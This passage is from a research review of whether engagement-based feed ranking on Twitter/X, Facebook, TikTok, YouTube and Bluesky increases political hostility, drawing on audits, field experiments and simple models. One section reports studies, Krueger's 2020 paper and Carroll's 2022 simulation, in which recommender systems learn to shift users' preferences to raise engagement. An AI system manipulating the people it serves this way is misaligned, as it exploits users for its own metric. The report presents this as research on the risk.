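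The ranking matched participants' preferences only in part. They liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (0.06), but they liked the political tweets that ranking had selected less than those in the chronological feed (0.18). Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking kept people on the platform longer, so the system seems to have been good at holding attention but rather poor at selecting political posts that users would have chosen themselves.

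When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what each person said they wanted to see, anger and partisan animosity fell. However, almost all of the fall in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The study had only around 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that division would disappear if users got what they asked for.

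An independent audit from the same period, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found that ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

Later work on X looked at who gains from ranking. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 268,000 posts from each type of feed, collected during an experiment in the summer of 2023. Posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common in the ranked feed, and posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common, and liberal posts about 3 per cent. For both Democrats and Republicans, the boost to activists was larger for those on their own side. Users on both sides therefore saw less news and more campaigning, though also much more entertainment. *Rabble-Rousers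 in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a study of the 2024 election in which Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 automated test accounts on X. The study found that right-leaning accounts gained most from exposure to users who did not follow them.

#### Why replies matter so much

Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), this opened the system to public audit. In the documentation, a predicted reply carried up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, an even larger ratio than in the example of posts A and B.

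In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values of 715 American users, recruited in September and October 2024, with the values expressed in posts. They used a language model to label the posts for values such as tradition, security or caring for others. On a scale from −1 (perfect opposition) to 1 (perfect agreement), users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts by accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those that ranking promoted. So users tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but ranking favoured the posts from those accounts that matched their values less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

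Epstein and colleagues propose that people like and repost what they agree with, but often reply to what annoys them. Among Democrats, likes had a correlation of 0.25 with the user's values, and replies −0.07. If the system treats each angry reply as a sign of interest, it shows the user more posts of that kind, which provoke more replies. This explanation fits the audit by Milli and her co-authors well, but it is still a hypothesis, because the engagement data came from only 149 people, replies made up less than 7 per cent of it, and nobody tested the effect of changing the weight on replies.

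Together, the audits are good evidence that ranking on Twitter and X showed people angrier and more hostile political posts than a chronological feed would have. The effects on individual posts were small to moderate. Nearly all the evidence on hostility comes from American users in 2023, and the company can change its ranking at any time.

### TikTok and YouTube

Most people on TikTok watch the "For You" feed, which is almost entirely recommendations, so there is no chronological feed to compare it with. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used automated accounts instead. In each of 323 runs over 27 weeks, an account located in New York, Texas or Georgia watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, or none, and then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

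Republican accounts got about 11.5 per cent more videos favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5 per cent more videos from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Both kinds of account got more attacks on the other party than praise for their own.

That last finding does not by itself show amplification, because creators may have uploaded more attacks. Without a baseline, the study can't separate the effect of supply from that of ranking. Ibrahim and colleagues found that likes, views and other visible engagement metrics did not explain the gap between the parties, but they could not determine what did. They could classify only the videos with transcripts, about 23 per cent of the total.

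Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Some of that viewing therefore reflects what people were already looking for, and the familiar earlier account, in which recommendations lead viewers step by step into extremism, does not explain all of it. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, attributes more to ranking. According to the study, recommendations favour politicians from parties at the extremes, whose style suits engagement-based ranking, and videos a person has already watched steer later recommendations in the same political direction. Twitter's ranking, by contrast, had amplified France's far-left and far-right parties less than its moderate ones. The YouTube and Twitter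 findings differ in platform, year and baseline, so neither refutes the other, but together they give little support to a general rule that ranking favours extreme politicians.

### Could a feed learn to change its users?

The discussion so far has assumed that users' tastes are fixed and that the system tries to match them. If Russell is right, a system may also learn to change those tastes in ways that make its users more predictable.

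David Krueger and colleagues named the underlying process in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). An auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the mix of inputs it will later receive. A feed's inputs are its users. If a feed shows a lot of boxing, some users may become boxing fans and others may leave. Either change leaves the feed with an audience that likes boxing more.

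Such a shift can be an accident. To define when it is not, Krueger and his co-authors distinguish whether an incentive to change users is present, revealed or pursued. The incentive is *present* if changing users would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would learn to change them given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system actually does so. For a system that only predicts the response to the next post, the incentive may be present but is not revealed.

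Krueger and his colleagues tested this in simple artificial environments and found that changing the training method could reveal the incentive, for example by adding an outer process that adjusted the learning system according to its results over a longer period. Platforms do something loosely similar when they test several versions of a ranking system and keep the one that retains the most users. A company could therefore select for behaviour that changes users, even if no single model was trained to plan ahead. No published test has shown this on a real platform.

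In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues simulated a recommender that learned to maximise engagement over time with users whose preferences shifted with what they saw. Without any restriction, its recommendations scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at the end and −0.08 by those they had started with. In effect, it had changed users to like what it recommended. With a penalty for shifting preferences, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. The penalty therefore reduced engagement somewhat, but the recommendations also suited users' original preferences.

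These simulations show that the mechanism is coherent and that designers could, in principle, restrain it. They can't show how easily real people change, because how easily the simulated users change is an assumption built into each simulation.

Evidence from real users supports only part of Russell's claim. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned some X users on the chronological feed to switch to the ranked one for about seven weeks. These users started to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds came to contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had not switched. The ranking had changed its own future inputs, but it may have done so only by showing people accounts they turned out to like. The study did not test whether these users became easier to predict or whether the system was rewarded for changing them. A change in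 the accounts people follow also does not establish a change in hostility, which has to be measured separately.

### Division without engagement ranking

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested whether a platform without ranking would be fairly peaceful, as it should be if ranking were the main source of division online. They simulated a platform whose 500 users were all played by a language model. Each user had a profile based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

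The simulated users sorted themselves by party almost completely, with about 92 per cent of ties within a party. The average segregation score was −0.84, on a scale where −1 means that every tie is within a party. The top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and more partisan users got slightly more attention.

Larooij and Törnberg's description of these problems as arising without recommendation algorithms doesn't quite fit the basic version, in which half of each feed came from strangers' posts that had many reposts. Their chronological version, which removed this ranking, is a fairer test. Attention became much more equal there, but segregation did not fall, and the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger. Their explanation is that people repost what provokes them, reposts bring new followers, and the network grows along party lines even if no software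 favours a side.

This result would be important if the simulated users behaved like people, but *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that they do. The researchers used the same kind of simulation but removed a few lines from each profile, such as "You are a strong Democrat", the user's vote in 2020, and lists of people and groups the user loved or hated. They kept the rest, including whether the user was liberal or conservative. Segregation fell from nearly complete to a level approaching that of real Twitter networks. In one real network, made up of American legislators, 21.5 per cent of ties crossed party lines.

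The likely reason is that a survey records an opinion whether or not the person cares about it, while a language model treats every line of its profile as an instruction. A man who gives the other party 5 degrees on a feeling thermometer may post mostly about fishing, but the model simulating him acts like someone who hates the other party. Changing what users could see about each other made little difference, so the segregation seems to have come mostly from the models' private profiles.

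Other simulations are similarly sensitive. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reproduced an echo chamber from an earlier simulation, but when it switched to a different language model, neighbours no longer came to share opinions. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), simulated users often drift towards consensus, the opposite of what Larooij and Törnberg found. The method may still be useful for narrower questions. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), simulated users who saw more verified news engaged with it more, as participants did in a comparable human study.

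Studies of real platforms provide better evidence that people divide themselves. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes a Twitter experiment in which automated accounts with no political preference each started by following one news source. Five months later, their networks and the content they saw depended heavily on the politics of that first source, and the researchers found no evidence that bias in the platform's feed caused this. Epstein and his co-authors likewise found that people follow accounts that share their values. Ranking seems to add hostility to feeds that users have already sorted, so switching it off would probably leave much of the sorting in place.

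### Ranking for agreement across divides

A company could instead reward posts that people on opposing sides both value. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which lets volunteers on X add corrections or context to misleading posts. Twitter developed the system as Birdwatch, and the paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) explains how it selects notes.

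Suppose 70 per cent of raters lean left and the rest lean right. Among left-leaning raters, 90 per cent like note A, but only 10 per cent of right-leaning raters do. Note B appeals to 60 per cent of each group. A simple average would favour A by 66 per cent to 60, while a bridging system would choose B.

The system does this without asking anyone about their politics. It uses matrix factorisation, a technique that looks for patterns in a large table of ratings, and it explains each rating as a sum:

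predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all of these values from the ratings alone. If one group of raters keeps approving notes that another group rejects, the two groups end up with opposite viewpoint values. The raters' viewpoints then explain Note A's support, so the software attributes it mostly to the last term. It can't explain Note B's support this way, so it raises that note's general helpfulness instead. The system displays notes whose general helpfulness is high enough.

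In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen this way did better than notes chosen by average rating. On Twitter, people who saw the notes were significantly less likely to reshare the annotated posts. All of the researchers worked for Twitter. The result concerns the spread of misleading posts and does not show that anyone came to dislike the other side less. Under this method, a note that only one side finds helpful never appears, so the most divisive posts may be the ones that get no note.

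It is less certain whether the same idea would work for a whole feed. Larooij and Törnberg tried a version that favoured posts with signs of empathy and reasoning. It was the only one of their six changes that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and attention, but the share of connections within a party fell only from about 92 to 87 per cent, and attention became slightly more concentrated. Milli and her co-authors had a better result with a small change to their ranking by stated preference. When two tweets ranked equally, they put the less hostile one first, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

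A little evidence suggests that companies can make their feeds calmer without losing users, which they may worry about because they earn money from attention. Milli and colleagues cite a Twitter experiment in which moving hostile partisan posts further down the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. They also report that, according to specialists from several large platforms, using survey answers about what people want to see can improve retention. At least some of the hostility in ranked feeds may therefore bring the companies no extra revenue.

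## Experiments on whether feeds change political attitudes

It takes an experiment to establish that a more hostile feed makes its readers more hostile, because an audit measures only what the feed contains. Since 2018, researchers have changed the feeds of tens of thousands of randomly chosen users, or paid them to leave a platform, and then asked how they felt about the other political side. Most of these experiments took place around American elections. Several found no effect on affective polarisation, and those that found one estimated it at about two degrees on the feeling thermometer.

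### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments that outside academics had helped to design. As Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, explains, a common proposal for reducing polarisation is to show people less from sources that share their politics. Three experiments tested this and similar changes for three months. Each had roughly 23,000 consenting American Facebook users, some of whom kept the ordinary feed for comparison:

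- Guess and co-authors (*Science*, 2023) replaced ranking with a chronological feed. They did the same with about 21,000 Instagram users.
- In a companion paper, Guess and co-authors removed all posts that other users had reshared.
- Nyhan and co-authors (*Nature*, 2023) cut the amount of content from like-minded sources by about a third.

Users with a chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users also saw less uncivil content.

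The three experiments hardly changed polarisation. The economist Cunningham (2023), who compiled the results with two other researchers, reports effects of less than 0.03 standard deviations in all three, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 0.03 either way. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of the scale past only about 1 per cent of other people. However, removing reshares reduced knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations.

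These results rule out a large effect of these particular changes over a few months. They are less informative about hostility, because none of the three changes targeted it. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced incivility but increased political content, and these two effects could have cancelled out. Reducing posts from like-minded sources is also an imprecise way to reduce hostility. A like-minded source may be a cousin who posts mostly about gardening, and the replacement posts may include insults from a politician on the other side.

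Some summaries go further than the evidence. In introducing an interview with Guess, the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* suggests that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". But the participants had used ranked feeds for years before the experiment, and if ranking had polarised them in that time, three months without it might not have undone the effect. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* similarly doubts that such a short break would change people's opinions on immigration or healthcare, let alone whether they attend protests. This criticism is fair, but the experiment also provides no evidence that ranking does gradual damage.

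### Facebook's emergency changes

Bagchi and co-authors objected in *Science* in 2024 that Facebook had changed its ranking during the study. Around the November 2020 election, the company introduced emergency measures against misinformation, and the share of news from untrustworthy sources in users' feeds fell. The comparison group therefore had a ranked feed with less of this news than usual for part of the study.

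Because the groups were randomly assigned and lived through the same election, the difference between them is still the effect of replacing the ranked feed of that time with a chronological one. It is less certain that the effect would be the same with Facebook's ordinary ranking. The objection applies most to the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content, because the emergency measures reduced that content in the ranked feed.

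The null result on polarisation is probably less affected. Cunningham notes that participants answered the surveys after an average of about a month and a half of treatment. The experiment began in late September, so much of the exposure that could have shaped their answers came before the election. But if the emergency measures also made the ranked feed calmer, the experiment compared two fairly calm feeds, and ordinary ranking might have been more polarising.

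The dispute also shows how much outside researchers depend on a platform's cooperation. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, and they list undisclosed changes to the algorithm as a limitation of their study.

### Leaving the platform altogether

Deactivation experiments remove the whole feed, including the accounts a person chose to follow. Allcott and co-authors paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This reduced ideological polarisation but had no statistically significant effect on affective polarisation.

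In 2020 a larger team, again led by Allcott, repeated the experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom left the platforms for the six weeks before the election. This time the effects on both kinds of polarisation were close to zero (*PNAS*, 2024). People who left Facebook reported slightly fewer net votes for Donald Trump, but the difference did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

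Asimovic and co-authors (*PNAS*, 2021) ran a similar test in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the main division is ethnic. They asked a few hundred Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019, around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left Facebook came to regard other ethnic groups less favourably than those who stayed, although the researchers had expected their views to improve.

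The effect seemed to depend on where people lived. In towns with few members of other groups, Facebook may have been one of the few places where a Bosniak came across ordinary Serbs or Croats, and leaving it meant a week of television and conversation within their own group. Every deactivation experiment compares using a platform with whatever people do instead, which could improve or worsen their view of other groups. This experiment covered one unusual week, around a painful anniversary, but its result is a clear counterexample to the assumption that less social media means less division.

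### Raising and lowering hostility on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only the hostile content in participants' X feeds. *Science* published a later version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers did not need X's cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed before it appeared.

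A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile, and these made up about a tenth of all posts in the feeds.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes for the first three. There were 1,256 participants in two parallel trials:

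- In one trial, 727 people either kept their normal feed or had hostile posts moved far down it. Those with the altered feed saw 91 per cent fewer such posts. Afterwards they felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the comparison group (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 4.06).
- In the other, 529 people either kept their normal feed or had extra hostile posts inserted, which raised their exposure by 23 per cent. They ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

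Nearly three-quarters of participants said the experiment had not affected their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. While scrolling, participants also felt more anger and sadness when they saw more hostile posts and less when they saw fewer, by four to five points on a 100-point scale, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey.

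Both intervals come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues planned the trials to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting effects of 2 and 2.5 degrees, but the intervals were wider than their pilot had suggested, and the real chance was closer to 50 per cent. Studies with such a low chance of detecting an effect tend to overestimate it when they do find one. However, two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted, which would be unlikely if hostile posts had no effect.

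Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This complicates the usual account of why hostility spreads. If this is typical, a system that favours engagement may spread hostility mostly by promoting political posts, about a third of which are hostile.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

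Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. When the study began in July 2023, 3,759 of their 4,965 American participants (76 per cent) were already using the ranked feed, and the other 1,206 were using the chronological one. The researchers paid each person to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. This let them measure the effect of switching ranking off in the first group and switching it on in the second.

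Neither switch changed affective polarisation. This seems to conflict with the findings of Piccardi and colleagues, and with the audit by Milli and her co-authors, who found more hostility in Twitter's ranked feed than in the chronological one. The results may differ because the browser extension removed nearly all hostile posts, whereas switching between X's two feeds changes the amount of hostility much less and also changes many other things, including how much entertainment people see.

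Opinions on policy and current events did change, but only when ranking was switched on. Users who moved to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all these attitudes, they shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). The shift came mainly from Republicans and Independents. Democrats barely changed, but the sample was too small to test that difference reliably. If the pattern is real, ranking moved the two sides' positions further apart without making them dislike each other more.

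#### Why switching off had no effect

People who left the ranked feed did not move back towards liberal positions. On the same index, they moved 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal of the other effect would be −0.12, well outside that interval, so the switch-off experiment was large enough to detect one.

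Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the conservative activists whom users began to follow after moving to the ranked feed. A chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts, so a person who later switched ranking off would still see those activists' posts. Long-term users of the ranked feed didn't change whom they followed when they left it. The same explanation could apply to Facebook in 2020, where participants on the chronological feed still had the friends and pages they had added during years of ranking.

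If this is right, a regulator could not fully reverse the algorithm's effects by ordering a platform to switch off its ranking. The algorithm would stop recommending new accounts, but the networks it had already helped to build would remain.

Following habits may not be the whole explanation. Only about 10 per cent of the long-term ranked-feed users whose accounts the researchers could examine followed any conservative account, so following such accounts can't have kept the other 90 per cent's opinions in place. Perhaps opinions last once people have formed them, or perhaps ranking had never changed these users' opinions much.

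The two groups also differed from the start. The ranked feed was X's default, so the people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. They accept, however, that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain it.

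Many of these people had probably used the ranked feed before they opted out. If its effects were permanent, that earlier exposure should already have changed their views, leaving less for the experiment to change. The effect may have worn off, or the 2023 feed may have pushed their views in a new direction after Elon Musk bought the company. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to the ranked feed and later switch a random half of them back, but nobody in this experiment went through both changes.

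### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the browser-extension method for much longer. Their 9,386 American participants had altered or ordinary feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, between September 2024 and February 2025. The team chose two of the alternative rankings and picked the other three through a competition among researchers:

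1. Move up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
2. Do the same, and also move down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
3. Replace political posts with ones that break stereotypes, for example a liberal group that takes a conservative position.
4. Replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
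5. Add news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

The researchers had decided in advance to pool the five groups. Together, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between the two party thermometers by about 1.5 degrees. When the rankings were analysed separately, only the one that also moved insults down and the one that added news had a significant effect. Each group had only about 1,400 people, so this difference is weak evidence that these two worked better than the other three.

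Stray and colleagues describe the 1.5-degree change as similar to the 2.1-degree change that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the first is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, and the second is a change in warmth towards the other party alone.

The effects on the companies were small and mixed. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences. There was no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

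Three of the ten outcomes that the researchers had registered in advance changed significantly. If the rankings had no effect, about one test in twenty would be significant by chance, so three in ten is more than chance would usually produce. But the effect on polarisation is small enough that it could still be a false positive. The sample also leaned Democratic (62 per cent) and excluded anyone who removed the extension within a week.

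The null results of the 2020 Meta experiments and the positive result of 2024 are compatible with the same small effect, provided the two indices are on roughly comparable scales. The Meta experiments' intervals extended about 0.03 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so they could easily have missed a true effect of 0.027.

### What people believe about the other side

A feed may also change how hostile people think everyone else is. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a test of this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own ranking systems. The researchers assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, another was chronological, and a third, "diversified" feed reduced the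 influence of extreme users. The researchers also planned for the diversified feed to rank toxic posts lower and draw at least a quarter of its partisan content from the other side.

The engagement feed showed people more contentious posts than either alternative. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, people who used this feed also overestimated partisan animosity and were less accurate about what others considered acceptable. These misperceptions could matter for lawmaking even if nobody's own feelings changed, because a voter who expects only contempt from the other party has little reason to support a joint bill.

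*Nature* sent the plan for Brady and colleagues (2026), *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, to referees before the researchers had any results, and published the referees' reports with the paper. One referee pointed out that higher estimates of hostility are mistaken only if the real level is lower. A hostile feed could also make its readers more hostile, in which case the higher estimates might be accurate. To tell whether a feed is changing people's attitudes or misleading them about others, researchers have to measure what people themselves think is acceptable as well as what they believe about others.

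The same referee considered the planned sample of 1,600 too small to detect a change in participants' own animosity. The planned study could detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Levy (*American Economic Review*, 2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets from either political side and found reductions in animosity of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations with 17,635 participants. The referee counted those among the larger effects in the field. Even with 2,000 people, a null result on animosity in the Bluesky study would be weak evidence that the feeds made no difference.

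Levy's result also shows that contact with opposing views can reduce polarisation, but an earlier Twitter experiment by Bail and co-authors found that it increased polarisation. The kind of content people see from the other side probably matters as much as the amount.

### The results side by side

In the table, "SD" means standard deviations. Ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

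| Experiment | Participants and length | Change | Effect on hostility | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and co-authors, 2020 | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, 3 months | Chronological feed | Under 0.03 SD (about ±0.03) | Less time on the platforms, more untrustworthy content |
| Guess and co-authors, 2020 | About 23,000 on Facebook, 3 months | No reshared posts | Under 0.03 SD (about ±0.03) | News knowledge fell by 0.07 SD |
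| Nyhan and co-authors, 2020 | About 23,000 on Facebook, 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | Under 0.03 SD (about ±0.03) | No significant change in other attitudes |
| Allcott and co-authors, 2020 | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, 6 weeks | Deactivation | Close to zero | Possibly fewer net votes for Trump |
| Asimovic and co-authors, 2019 | A few hundred Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 1 week | Deactivation | Colder views of other ethnic groups | Less knowledge of the news |
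| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | 727 on X, 1 week | Far fewer hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party (0.15 to 4.06) | Less anger and sadness while scrolling |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | 529 on X, 1 week | More hostile posts | 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party (0.17 to 4.79) | More anger and sadness while scrolling |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | 1,206 on X, 7 weeks | Ranking switched on | None detected | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative (0.04 to 0.21) |
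| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | 3,759 on X, 7 weeks | Ranking switched off | None detected | No significant change in opinions |
| Stray and colleagues, 2024–25 | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X, up to 6 months | Five "prosocial" rankings, pooled | 0.027 SD lower (p < 0.05) | Slightly worse user experience |
| Brady and colleagues, 2024 | 2,000 on Bluesky, 8 weeks | Engagement, chronological or diversified feed | Engagement feed led people to overestimate partisan animosity | More contentious posts in the engagement feed |

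The years given are when the experiments took place. Several were published much later. Nearly all the participants were American adults who agreed to take part. The browser-extension studies could change feeds only on desktop computers, although many people mostly use their phones.

### One person's feed and everyone's feed

All of these experiments left most people's feeds unchanged. The claim that ranking divides a society is about changing everyone's feed at once, which can have a very different effect.

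A simple model separates them. Suppose a new ranking changes a person's hostility by

change = a × (1 if the person has the new feed, otherwise 0) + b × (share of the population that has it)

Suppose a new feed lowers a person's hostility by 0.2 degrees if they have it themselves, and by up to 3 degrees more in proportion to the share of all users who have it. In an experiment that gives the feed to 20,000 people out of 200 million, that share is 0.0001, so the second effect is practically zero for everyone. The researchers compare users with and without the new feed, find a difference of 0.2 degrees and report a null result. But if the platform gave the new feed to all its users, hostility would fall by 3.2 degrees.

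The sign of *b* could also be positive. If Facebook became calmer, its angriest users might move to another platform, where they would meet only each other. A null result for individuals is therefore compatible with a large benefit to society, a large harm, or no effect. It neither supports nor refutes the claim that ranking divides society.

There are good reasons to think *b* is not zero. People talk to each other, so a participant with a calm feed can still be influenced by a brother who argues online. People also write posts to do well in the ranked feed, and a participant who switches to a chronological feed still reads those posts. Both effects make the treated and untreated groups more alike, which shrinks the measured difference.

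Politicians and news media are the clearest example. The Polish party that told Facebook it had made its posts more negative was responding to a change that affected the whole country. An experiment that changed the feeds of a few thousand voters through a browser extension would not give a party reason to rewrite its posts. If ranking divides people mainly by rewarding politicians for attacks, experiments that randomise individual users will miss most of the effect, however many users take part.

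Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them, because users influence one another, people who write posts would have different incentives, and the change would also reach phones. The prediction is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

The experiments' short duration is a separate problem. Participants in the longest one had altered feeds for about six months, while American affective polarisation increased over decades. Nobody has randomly assigned people to grow up with or without a ranked feed.

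To estimate *b*, researchers would have to randomise whole communities, for example by changing the ranking for everyone in some cities and nobody in others, and then follow local politicians and newspapers as well as voters. Natural experiments come closer to this. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya compared regions as 3G mobile internet reached them, and found that confidence in government fell on average. But mobile internet brings messaging, video and uncensored news along with ranked feeds, so this kind of comparison can't isolate the effect of ranking. A platform could run the city experiment with its existing software, but outside researchers would have to persuade most of a city's residents to install a browser extension.

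## Whether small effects add up over years

When the short experiments on feeds found any effect, it was about two degrees on a 100-point feeling thermometer. A change that small would not stop a country from passing a law, so the argument for gradual loss of control depends on small effects adding up over years. If they fade instead, large long-term changes must have other causes.

### A model of accumulation

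Suppose that feeds add *e* points of hostility each year, and that a share *d* of the accumulated effect fades each year. Then:

next year's effect = (1 − d) × this year's effect + e

The effect levels off at e/d, where the amount that fades each year equals the amount that feeds add. If feeds add 0.5 thermometer points a year and half the effect fades each year, the limit is 1 point, and the effect nearly reaches it in four years. If only 5 per cent fades each year, the limit is 10 points, but the effect approaches it much more slowly, reaching 4 points after ten years and 6.4 after twenty.

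The ceiling depends on the rate of fading, *d*, as much as on the yearly effect, *e*, and short experiments estimate only *e*. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed the gap between Americans' warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 points. If ordinary ranking widened that gap by 1.5 points a year, the ceiling would be 3 points with fast fading and 30 points with slow fading, and 30 points is about as much as the gap has grown since 1978.

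If users have already reached the ceiling, removing the feed for a year would not distinguish the two cases either. The effect would fall by a share *d* of e/d, which is *e*. Hostility would therefore fall by half a point in both cases, from 1 to 0.5 or from 10 to 9.5, so Meta's three-month experiments could not have told them apart. Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years.

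The model also leaves out the possibility that hostility breeds more hostility, as in the cascades Kasirzadeh describes. If existing hostility generates a further share *g* of itself each year, the ceiling becomes e/(d − g). With *d* at 5 per cent and *g* at 3 per cent, the ceiling rises from 10 points to 25. If *g* is larger than *d*, hostility keeps rising until it reaches the end of the scale. Nobody has measured *g*, so the model shows which conditions the gradual argument depends on, but not whether those conditions hold.

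### How long effects last

Researchers rarely survey participants again long after a feed experiment ends, and no published follow-up seems to estimate *d* for affective polarisation. The nearest evidence concerns trust in the media. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) describes an American field experiment that set people's browsers to open partisan news sites by default. The change did not substantially shift their political opinions, but it caused a long-term loss of trust in mainstream media. Some effects can therefore last, but anyone who kept the new default would have continued to see partisan news, so it is hard to tell whether the effect lasted because it faded slowly or because exposure continued.

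Other effects probably fade much sooner, such as the anger and sadness Piccardi and colleagues recorded while people scrolled. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* compared people with themselves over time and linked Twitter use to a rise of 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarisation. If that rise is a passing mood, a year of repeated use would add very little to polarisation.

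Even a large change in a political attitude can fade quickly. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) lists American surveys on whether people trust the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. In polls by CBS and the New York Times, the share who did rose from 31 per cent in January 2001 to 55 per cent that October, after the September 11 attacks. By July 2002 it was 38 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the increase had gone in nine months. A single shock differs from a feed that people read every day, and dislike of the other party may fade more slowly than a burst of national unity. But the argument for a gradual loss of control still needs evidence that changes in attitude last.

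### Polarisation in twelve democracies

Long-run surveys show how much polarization has changed in total, whatever the cause. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, combines 149 surveys from twelve wealthy democracies over about four decades to measure how much more warmly people rated their own party than the others. In the United States, this gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The table shows the average change in the gap in points per year.

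| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
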